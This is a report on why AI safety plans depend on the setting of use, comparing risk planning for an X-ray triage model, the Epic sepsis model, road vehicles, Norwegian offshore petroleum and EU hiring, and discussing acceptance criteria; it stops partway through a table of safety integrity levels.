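A safety plan has to cover the hazards, the size of the risks and the criteria for accepting them. If these depend on where the system is used, a plan written without considering the domain is incomplete.

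A simulation of an X-ray queue gives good evidence about hazards. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, took arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg and simulated 11,000 days, or about a million X-rays. They measured the time from X-ray to report under different rules for the queue. These are their results for patients with a collapsed lung:

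| Queue | Collapsed lungs missed by the AI | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival, no AI | – | 80.1 minutes | 14.8 hours |
| AI set for few false alarms | 18% | 35.6 minutes | 19.6 hours |
| AI set for few misses | 5% | 36.7 minutes | 21.6 hours |
| AI set for few false alarms, plus a maximum wait | 18% | 38.5 minutes | 16.3 hours |

With AI, the average wait fell by more than half, but the longest wait grew. Cutting the miss rate to 5%, as in the hospital example, did not shorten the longest wait, probably because the extra false alarms moved more images ahead in the queue. A rule that moved any image to the front once it had waited too long did shorten it. Each longest wait is a single extreme among tens of thousands of simulated cases, so the smaller differences between them mean little. Still, an engineer who studied only the model would have found the misses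 but overlooked the long waits that harm patients.

This is a weakness of failure mode and effects analysis, the component-by-component method that many teams use. Khlaaf argues that engineers designed it for hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates, and that it does not capture how a whole system behaves. A team that uses it for the X-ray model therefore needs a second analysis of the queue. One candidate is STPA, a method for analysing how people and machines control a system. Its handbook, as quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), includes the surroundings in its definition of a hazard, which leads to a loss "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions".

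For AI systems built on language models, the context of use includes software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that prompts, connected tools and users' workflows strongly shape what such a model does, so changing any of them can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that with a few exceptions a safety question can't be posed properly without specifying a context. A phishing email, for example, may read like any other email that asks the recipient to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents, so the simulation is better support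 for a hospital's plan.

The premise about severity and exposure is the least controversial. Participants in a US research workshop agreed on it even though they disagreed about how to define safety. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Exposure can matter just as much. In the hospital example, 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, so a model that misses 5% of collapsed lungs leaves five patients unflagged in every 10,000 X-rays. Baltruschat and colleagues found collapsed lungs in 3.8% of a sample of 600 X-rays from the Hamburg hospital, where most of the patients were inpatients. At that rate, a model that also missed 5% of collapsed lungs would leave 19 patients unflagged in every 10,000 X-rays.

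Regulators or organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk, not the domain itself. NIST's framework has each organisation determine its own risk tolerance, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires test thresholds to be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Neither gives a figure, and whoever sets one needs to know the domain.

The plan also depends on where the system is used because it has to schedule the gathering of evidence for the safety case. The claim in a safety case holds only "in a given context", as *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) puts it, so a team that has not named the context cannot know which tests to schedule.

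### The objection that some failures occur everywhere

Some types of failure are common to AI systems in every field. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) observe that, whatever a system's task, its performance can fall rapidly on data unlike its training data. They propose a generic method of safety analysis that engineers would refine for each application. If they are right, a provider could write much of the plan before it has any customers.

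This objection limits the premise about hazards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, are harmful wherever they appear. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, adds that changing the model itself is sometimes the most useful step developers can take. For instance, the X-ray provider could train on more images from portable machines, which would benefit every customer.

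The other premises still hold almost entirely. The same drop in accuracy may cause a short delay in one place and a death in another, and how widespread a failure is does not determine how much of it anyone should accept. Even the generic failure is partly local, because a team can only tell whether its data differ from the training data by looking at both. The provider can therefore write a shared list of failures and run shared tests, but each site has to add the consequences and the limits.

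### The objection that one law covers every setting

A safety plan depends on where the system is used, even though Article 9 of the AI Act sets the same requirements for a medical device, an exam grader and a program that ranks job applicants.

But the article can't specify the foreseeable risks or the test thresholds for every system, because both depend on the intended purpose. The provider also has to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. A common law can therefore set the steps, require testing before release and define the minimum every provider must do. This is valuable, especially in fields with no safety tradition of their own, but each provider still has to work out what to write under each step.

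Ringstad and colleagues go further and argue that the Act's concept of risk, which they link to societal and human values, does not match the one engineers use for major accidents. This is somewhat unfair to Article 9, which covers health and safety as well as fundamental rights. Their criticism has more force against the article's restriction to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The provider can warn a clinic that the X-ray system needs a radiologist, but only the clinic can hire one for the night shift, so the clinic has to supply that part of the plan.

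### The same model in three settings

Suppose the hospital also installs its X-ray model in the intensive care unit, and a small clinic with no radiologist at night buys a copy. The three settings largely share the same health care rules, but many entries in the plan change.

| Plan entry | Hospital queue | Intensive care unit | Clinic at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Adults, mostly standing at a fixed machine | Adults lying in bed, portable scanners | Patients who arrive after the radiologist has left |
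| Main hazard | An unflagged image waits too long | The model misses a collapsed lung in a patient on a ventilator | A flagged image waits until morning |
| Test before use | The hospital's own X-rays | X-rays of patients lying down, checked against CT scans | A timed drill from the flag to a doctor's decision |
| Criterion | Highest rate of misses | Separate rates for large and small collapses | Longest time from the flag to the decision |
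| Safeguard | Maximum wait for unflagged images | Close observation and bedside ultrasound | A remote radiologist on call |
| Person responsible | Clinical safety lead | Senior intensive care doctor | Doctor on duty |

In intensive care, the main change is in the images, because very ill patients usually have to lie down for an X-ray and the trapped air then collects where it is harder to see. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial product on such X-rays from emergency and intensive care patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, using CT scans to confirm which lungs had collapsed. They counted each side of the chest separately, giving 114 sides with a collapsed lung and 340 without. The software detected 61% of the collapsed lungs. If the illustrative model did no better in intensive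 care, it would fail to flag 39 of every 100 collapsed lungs, compared with five in the main hospital.

The Tokyo software detected 97% of large collapses, the kind that may need a chest tube, but only 45% of small ones. A single miss rate would hide this difference, so the unit's plan needs a separate criterion for each size. The unit can't ignore small collapses, because ventilation can make them grow. The false alarms also had local causes. Ten of the 19 came from skin folds that looked like the edge of a lung. The study covers one product in one hospital, and all its patients had had CT scans, so they were probably sicker than average. Another unit should therefore run its own test rather than rely on these figures.

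Users' skill also mattered. In the Tokyo study, trainee doctors found 57% of the collapsed lungs with the software's help, up from 47% without it. Specialists showed no significant gain in detection, but they raised fewer false alarms with the software. A plan that relies on the AI to support doctors therefore has to specify which doctors.

At the clinic, the model could work perfectly and still not help anyone, because it moves an image to the front of a queue that no one will read until morning. Staff might then start to treat the flag as a diagnosis and send unflagged patients home, although the provider intended the system only to order the queue. The clinic has to decide who receives the flag at night and what that person may do, or leave the system off.

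A large trial shows how much depends on what happens after AI flags an X-ray. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, reported in March 2026 on 93,326 X-rays requested by general practitioners in England. On randomly chosen days, AI moved suspicious images up the queue for radiologists to read. Radiologists' median reporting time fell from 47 hours to 34, according to the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, but the time to a cancer diagnosis did not change significantly (44 days with prioritisation and 46 without). Patients still had to wait for scans, clinic appointments and meetings of specialists. A collapsed lung needs much faster treatment than cancer, so the result may not carry over to an emergency queue, but the clinic at night has the same kind of bottleneck.

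The provider can write some entries once because they stay the same in all three settings. These include the model's version, the separation of training and test data, and the checks on development tools.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of performance failing to carry over is a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released the model in 2018 to score patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Developers often measure such models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

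In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 27,697 patients in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised alerts for only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

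The new hospital's different population is only one possible reason for this result, which people often cite as proof that the model failed there. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Some of the gap therefore comes from this difference in measurement. The lesson for a safety plan is much the same either way, because a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have expected early warnings and received many that were late or wrong.

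A later comparison better isolates the effect of the setting. Researchers examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across independent tests.

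Epic has since replaced the model. Version 2, released in November 2022, uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each site trains it on local data (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025.

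Even the better model needed a different alert threshold at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Local laboratory routines also mattered, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, a limitation that affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues tested only locally tuned versions, so their study does not show how well the model would perform at a new site without tuning.

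### Which errors grow when a model moves

The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (October 2025) found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity at new sites, meaning they raised more false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of real cases they detected, stayed above 85% in most tests. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports that a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou still detected 99.4% of cases in a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh, but wrongly flagged about 40% of the normal images. A skin cancer model in the same paper missed more cases when it was moved to a new site. Its detection rate for melanomas fell from 45% on images from Vienna to 19% on images from Barcelona.

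A hospital therefore cannot assume it knows whether misses or false alarms will increase, and the plan should schedule a local test for both. Misses are the obvious danger when a system prioritises X-rays, but false alarms can also defeat the purpose of prioritising them. In the simulation by Baltruschat and colleagues, the benefit almost vanished once false alarms became very common, because nearly every image was marked urgent and a patient with a collapsed lung was back in an ordinary queue.

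## How medicine, road transport, offshore industry and hiring fill in the plan

Most industries where accidents can kill people already have rules on what a safety plan must contain, so providers seldom have to start from scratch. These rules reflect the accidents people in each industry fear most. Medicine, road transport and offshore petroleum have developed theirs over decades. Hiring has no comparable tradition, although the AI Act lists it as a high-risk use.

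### Medicine

Medical software usually harms patients indirectly. The X-ray system, for example, can harm a patient only when a doctor acts, or waits, because of its output.

The central standard for managing the risks of medical devices is ISO 14971, which calls its version of a safety plan a risk management plan. The scoping review *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* describes the standard as the main document on which the British and American regulators agree. The EU's medical device regulation also requires manufacturers to "establish and document a risk management plan for each device", as the consultancy Johner Institute points out in *Risk management plan*. The institute's list of common audit failures includes having only a general procedure instead of a plan for each device, having no doctor on the team, and leaving unclear which components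 the plan covers.

ISO 14971 requires the plan to contain:

- the scope, meaning the device and the stages of its life that the plan covers
- the people responsible for the work and those with authority to approve it
- how and when the team will review its risk work
- criteria for accepting risks, including risks whose probability nobody can estimate
- a method and criteria for judging the overall residual risk
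- checks that each safeguard is in place and that it works
- the collection of information during production and after release

This list doesn't include dates. The official guidance to the standard, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), mentions a time schedule only as something manufacturers can add. A plan could therefore satisfy ISO 14971 without giving dates for the tests, so the X-ray provider has to add them itself. The car industry's definition of a safety plan, by contrast, includes dates and milestones.

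The medical standard is more demanding about safeguards because it separates two checks that teams easily merge. For the rule that no unflagged image may wait beyond a set time, the first check confirms that the software contains the rule, and the second confirms that patients actually wait less. They will not wait less if nobody is reading the queue when the time limit is reached.

It is also stricter about acceptance criteria, although ISO (2019) lets the manufacturer set the acceptable levels. Where the team cannot estimate a probability, the guidance allows the team to judge the risk by severity alone. This suits AI, since a provider may suspect that its model does poorly on portable X-rays long before it can estimate how often the model will miss something. A missed collapsed lung can be fatal, so the provider would have to treat the suspected weakness as serious until tests showed otherwise.

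Manufacturers describe the conditions of use under "intended use", for which the guidance lists the medical purpose, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the place of use and the operating principle. They must also consider foreseeable misuse. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer labels a device for single use and warns against reusing it. Usability tests show that people understand the warning but that some will probably ignore it. The manufacturer must then analyse the risk of reuse anyway, and may need a safeguard outside the device's instructions and controls. The same problem arises when staff treat an unflagged X-ray as a normal one. Since a sentence in the manual will not stop them, every waiting image might need a label reading "not yet read by a radiologist".

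In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers submit a risk management file containing a plan, a risk assessment and a report, and refers them to ISO 14971. The FDA document asks for more detail on the setting than the ISO guidance does. The manufacturer should describe everyone who installs, maintains or uses the device, how much it automates compared with current care, and who may change settings such as alert thresholds. For the X-ray system, describing who may change settings would show whether a hospital administrator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms without telling the radiologists.

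The FDA document also warns that if all the diseased cases come from one instrument, a model can learn to recognise the instrument instead of the disease. For example, if most of the provider's images of collapsed lungs came from portable machines, the model might flag portable X-rays in general and still score well on test images from the same hospitals. The document recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data, such as data from entirely different clinical sites, and keeping those test data away from the developers.

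This text is still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. The two main device makers' associations have asked for changes because they consider the draft a one-size-fits-all approach that neglects simpler systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. Under the draft, testing is meant to match the risk, but makers of simple devices cannot tell from it which recommendations the agency will waive. The risk management file is a safer basis for planning, since the FDA already recommends one in its general guidance on device software.

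A discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which the FDA (2026) issued on 18 August, may eventually help with the sorting. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it places devices on two axes, based on how independently they act and how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The X-ray queue is not generative AI, but the first axis would clearly separate it from a version that dismissed images without anyone reading them.

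Approval happens both inside and outside the company. The plan names the people in the company who may approve risk decisions. According to the Johner Institute, their authority includes the right to stop a release, a point companies regularly misunderstand. Outside the company, a notified body (a private assessor designated by a national authority) examines the plan for most EU devices of this kind, and the FDA examines the submission in the United States.

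The usual safeguard is a clinician who makes the final decision. A good score for the model alone would not show that the clinician and the model work well together, and the FDA draft treats this as something to test rather than assume. It describes reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. The Tokyo study made a similar comparison and found that software helped trainees detect more collapsed lungs.

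### Road vehicles

A car can kill people who never chose to use it, such as pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Under ISO 26262, engineers therefore rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. A brake that slams on at motorway speed would rate as dangerous on all three, while a fault in the cabin lighting might need only ordinary quality management.

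The level determines much of the safety plan, because it sets which methods the standard recommends and how independent the reviewers must be. At the strictest level, a reviewer of the most important documents must be independent, in management, resources and authority over release, of the department that wrote them. This requirement is more specific than ISO 14971, which leaves the choice of reviewers largely to the manufacturer.

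Automation can raise the risk ratings, because a driverless car has nobody on board who can steer around a problem. The team has to assume that the people inside cannot control the hazard, so functions that needed moderate care in an ordinary car may move to a stricter level.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera model that fails to recognise a cyclist. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It adds planning tasks for data, for safety requirements on the AI component, for an argument that the component meets them, and for measures during operation. A team might start from the requirement that a car stop for pedestrians on unlit roads in rain. It would then work out how accurately the model must detect them, what night-time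 images are needed to train and test it, and who will check those images for gaps.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers products that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and it gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the developer must either consider or justify leaving out. Developers also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. The standard does not prescribe a design method or a pass mark. This leaves room for new technology, but a skilled writer could also argue persuasively that an unsafe car is safe, so the standard relies heavily on the assessor.

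A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what these additions are for. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A search for malfunctions would probably have missed this flaw, because the software was working as designed. A review of the data and requirements under ISO/PAS 8800, or of UL 4600's list of pitfalls, would have been more likely to find it. Uber's self-driving division was also at fault because it had no dedicated safety manager, a gap that even a basic safety plan would have exposed.

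Developers describe the conditions of use as an operational design domain, which covers things like road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A good entry for the Uber car would include the road users it has to handle as well as the roads, because "urban roads" alone doesn't specify whether people cross between junctions.

No general law requires compliance with ISO 26262, but carmakers commonly require it of their suppliers by contract. In the EU, a national authority must approve a new type of vehicle before it is sold, and for fully automated vehicles it also assesses the manufacturer's safety management system. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The usual safeguard is a driver who can take over or, in a car without one, an automatic stop in the safest place the car can reach. The Tempe car had an operator, but she was looking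 away from the road in the seconds before the crash.

### Offshore petroleum

Safety planning on an oil platform focuses mainly on major accidents, such as blowouts, fires and capsizings. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, capsized and 123 people died. Such accidents are so rare that an operator can go decades without one and still learn little about how close it has come to one.

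Norwegian guidelines take account of this by defining risk as the consequences of an activity with associated uncertainty. Elsewhere, engineers usually combine the severity of harm with its probability. Suppose an operator is choosing between two AI systems that watch drilling data and warn of gas flowing into the well. In simulations, each detects 99 of 100 inflows, so the estimated probability of a miss is 1% for both. The first developer tested its system on wells in the operator's field, but the second used only wells from another part of the world. The second estimate is based on weaker knowledge, so under the Norwegian definition the second system carries more risk. In its plan, the operator would have to schedule further tests of that system or keep more safeguards around it.

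Uncertainty without a number is hard to compare with a limit, and a cautious engineer could always claim more of it. This makes it harder to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For a new AI system, though, a single probability can be more misleading than informative, because it doesn't show how closely the test data resemble the well in question. The Norwegian definition at least requires the team to state what it does not know.

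The other foundation is the barrier principle in section 5 of Norway's Management Regulations for the petroleum industry. Barriers are technical, operational and organisational measures that detect a dangerous condition, stop it from developing or limit the harm. Where an operator needs more than one barrier, the barriers must be sufficiently independent of each other. Staff must know which barriers are impaired, and the operator must compensate for the impairment.

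Each of these duties becomes harder with AI. If the new warning system and the old alarm read the same flow sensor, a fault in it can silence both, so the plan needs a task to trace where each barrier gets its information. Drillers who rely on the AI may also stop watching the fluid level in the tanks, and the operator then loses a barrier without removing any equipment. Impairment is also difficult to see. A gas detector with a broken cable normally reports a fault, but a model that receives unfamiliar data may keep producing output that looks normal.

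Havtil, the regulator, explained in a 2025 memorandum how its regulations apply to AI. The regulations mostly state what a safeguard has to achieve rather than which technology to use, so they cover AI without a separate law. But each operator then has to decide what "sufficient independence" means for a trained model, and two operators may reasonably disagree.

The operator describes the conditions of use for each installation, including its wells, pressures and equipment, and sets performance requirements for its barriers. The operator also remains responsible for safety. Havtil gives its consent at major steps, such as putting a platform into use or modifying it substantially, but it does not approve every piece of software. An AI tool that arrives as an ordinary update may therefore reach the control room without outside review, which makes the operator's own plan the main check. The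 customary safeguard is an emergency shutdown system that can work independently of other systems. An AI that helps to run the process should not be able to disable it.

### Hiring

Recruitment software can harm a person's livelihood and their right to equal treatment without physically injuring anyone. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine the AI Act's requirements for recruitment software that uses another company's language model. They worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and turned the Act's Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist with guiding questions.

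Their recruitment system has five stages, which make a convenient frame for a hazard analysis. The hazards and checks below are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | How a qualified applicant can lose out | Task for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Software extracts facts from the CV | It misreads an unusual layout and loses a job | Compare extracted facts with a sample of CVs |
| Representation | Software turns the text into numbers | Career breaks or names affect the result | Change one such detail and see whether the result moves |
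| Scoring | Software compares the CV with the job description | The job description contains a needless requirement | Have someone who does the job review the description |
| Shortlisting | Software ranks the applicants | The cut-off falls just above a group of similar scores | Read a random sample from below the cut-off |
| Final decision | Recruiters choose | They see only the shortlist | Give recruiters access to rejected applications |

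Hiring needs a different definition of the hazard. Most jobs attract more qualified applicants than there are places, so a plan cannot aim to prevent every rejection of a qualified person. It can instead define the hazard as an applicant falling below the cut-off for a reason unrelated to the job. Unlike a missed collapsed lung, which is a failure whatever caused it, a rejection is a failure only if it happened for such a reason, so the team has to investigate why applicants were rejected as well as count outcomes.

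Averages are also more misleading in hiring. Suppose 160 qualified men and 40 qualified women apply, and the system shortlists 120 of the men (75%) and 18 of the women (45%). It misses 62 qualified people. The provider then improves the model, which now shortlists 132 men and the same 18 women. The number of qualified people missed falls to 50. A safety engineer who tracked only that total would report success, even though all 12 additional places went to men. The plan therefore needs a criterion for the gap between groups as well as one for the overall rate.

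An unfair rejection also produces no visible accident. Applicants rarely learn why they failed, and employers never see how well the people they rejected would have worked. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Amazon's engineers found the problem by examining the model's behaviour, and a plan that relied on complaints might never have revealed it. The harm can also be more severe than a single rejection suggests, because a model used by many employers can reject the same person again and again.

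The choice of technology affects how much an auditor can find out. Older systems score a CV by its keywords, and Punzi and colleagues consider them comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. Such a system might overlook an applicant who wrote "kept the accounts" instead of "bookkeeping", but an auditor could see why. A language model would probably match both phrases to the same skill, but its score could also depend on details unrelated to the job, and an auditor would find it much harder to tell which ones.

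A third-party model makes this harder. The provider that sells the recruitment system must comply with the high-risk rules, but the developer of a closed model may keep the necessary information secret, and even an open model can be too complex for anyone to explain a particular score. The employer, who has to oversee the system, and the applicant, who may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, then lack that information too. The provider can use the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires to secure the information, and the plan can set a date for choosing another supplier if the answers have not arrived. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues helps the provider decide what to ask, but they leave quantitative evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that using it makes hiring fairer.

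The plan should record the conditions of use: the type of job, the country, the languages of the applications and the groups likely to apply. The country matters because the AI Act applies alongside national labour law and rules against discrimination. From 2 December 2027, the Act will require risk management for hiring systems, but providers will normally assess their own compliance. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, goes further on this point by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor.

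The usual safeguard in hiring is a recruiter who makes the final decision. A radiologist who reads every image eventually sees the patients the X-ray system missed, but a recruiter who reads only the shortlist never sees the applicants the software wrongly rejected. Protecting those applicants requires a safeguard that covers people below the cut-off.

### One law for all sectors, or rules for each

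Hiring benefits from a general AI law because it has no safety regulator of its own. But machinery makers had a detailed safety law before the AI Act, and in 2026 EU legislators decided to regulate their AI through that law.

Annex I of the European Union's AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, and each sector's own law has to incorporate the high-risk requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, effective 27 July.

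The legislators' stated reason is that applying both laws to a machine "might lead to overlaps". A company that builds a robot with an AI system for detecting people could have had to show compliance twice, once for the AI and once for the machine. EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the company should in principle need only one assessment under the new arrangement.

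The European Trade Union Confederation replies in Social Europe that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The amendment supports this. Its recital 37 describes the Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them" and lists provisions that let companies fold AI risks into their existing systems. The legislators also created a power to switch off individual duties that a product law already covers, and could have used it for machinery. Overlap was a reason to coordinate the two laws, but it did not require taking machinery out of the Act's direct reach. The Confederation attributes the decision to lobbying by parts of the industry.

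Its main complaint is that the safeguards now depend on later legislation. The European Commission has to write them into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can object within two months, or four if they extend the period, but they cannot rewrite the text, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out.

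The Confederation calls the wait a "two-year limbo". That is partly unfair to the decision on machinery, because the AI Act's requirements for regulated products now start on 2 August 2028 as well, so a machine maker would have had to wait even in Section A. But in Section A the requirements would have taken effect on that date without further action. In Section B, nothing takes their place until the delegated act applies, so the wait will be longer if the Commission is late.

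Another gap might remain even if the Commission acts on time, because the list of articles to carry over omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. One of those duties requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. Other laws protect people who work with machines, but a forklift driver could still lose a specific right to know that AI controls the brakes.

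In the meantime, every machine manufacturer must meet the essential health and safety requirements of the Machinery Directive, and from 20 January 2027 those of the Machinery Regulation that replaces it. The Regulation has rules, including an outside assessment, for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is less clear whether these rules cover a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The Confederation writes that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is right about data governance and bias but not about these safety components.

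Manufacturers may also follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, in which case their AI is presumed to meet the machinery requirements. The Confederation objects that standards can only explain legal duties, not create them. The quality management standard is the only harmonised standard available so far, and it contains no tests for an automatic brake.

The case for sector rules is strongest where a sector has experienced assessors and a law that already covers most of the danger, and machinery has both. The case is weaker where the sector law leaves missing requirements to be added later. A forklift maker should therefore plan now to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, because the delegated acts have to reflect those articles and a brake designed without test data or logs would be expensive to correct in 2028.

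### The four sectors compared

| | Medicine | Road vehicles | Offshore petroleum in Norway | Hiring in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Injury to a patient through a wrong or late decision | Death or injury in a collision | Major accident, such as a blowout or fire | Unfair rejection and loss of livelihood |
| Conditions of use | Intended use: patients, users, place and purpose | Operational design domain: roads, speeds, weather and road users | Wells, pressures and barriers of each installation | Job, country, languages and likely applicants |
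| Source of the plan | ISO 14971 and the EU medical device regulation; FDA recommendations in the US | ISO 26262, often by contract; ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add AI and autonomy | Management Regulations, which require a barrier strategy | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
| Approval | Company management, then a notified body or the FDA | Independent reviewers; a national authority in the EU, the manufacturer itself in the US | The operator, with Havtil's consent at major steps | Usually the provider itself |
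| Customary safeguard | A clinician decides | A driver takes over, or the car stops in a safe place | Independent emergency shutdown | A recruiter decides, but often sees only the shortlist |

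## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

In all four sectors, a plan needs criteria for acceptable risk, and the rules mostly let the organisations that build or run the system set the figures. The EU's AI Act does the same. Article 9(5), in the amended text on the European Commission's site, requires both the "residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. For example, ten hazards that each harm 0.25 people a year together harm 2.5.

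Article 9(8) requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For the X-ray queue, the metric could be sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs detected), and the threshold could be the lowest sensitivity the provider will accept. The draft standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria but specifies no acceptable levels, so providers will probably not get an official number.

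### Why the criteria come before the results

Fixing the criteria early helps providers resist pressure to release, and it also makes an inadequate model less likely to pass by luck. Suppose such a model has a 5% chance of passing a test that way. If the provider tries five such models on fresh images and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Moving the threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect.

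Repairing a system during a test also makes the result invalid. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each defect fixed. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the repaired one to fail again. A provider that retrains its X-ray model on the cases the model missed therefore has to restart the test with new images.

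The plan should specify the metric, the threshold, the number of test cases, the number of misses allowed and the procedure after a failed test. Norway's offshore rules require criteria for new technology to be "representative of the relevant conditions of use", as Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator Havtil, point out.

### A numerical target

Engineers often set a numerical target for the reliability of safeguards based on how often an accident can be tolerated. In an example from Lundteigen's textbook *Functional Safety* (2026), the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every five years without safeguards, but the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The safeguards therefore have to cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. If an automatic shutdown is the only safeguard, it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

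IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each band below includes its lower rate and excludes its higher one.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, for a function needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
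| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
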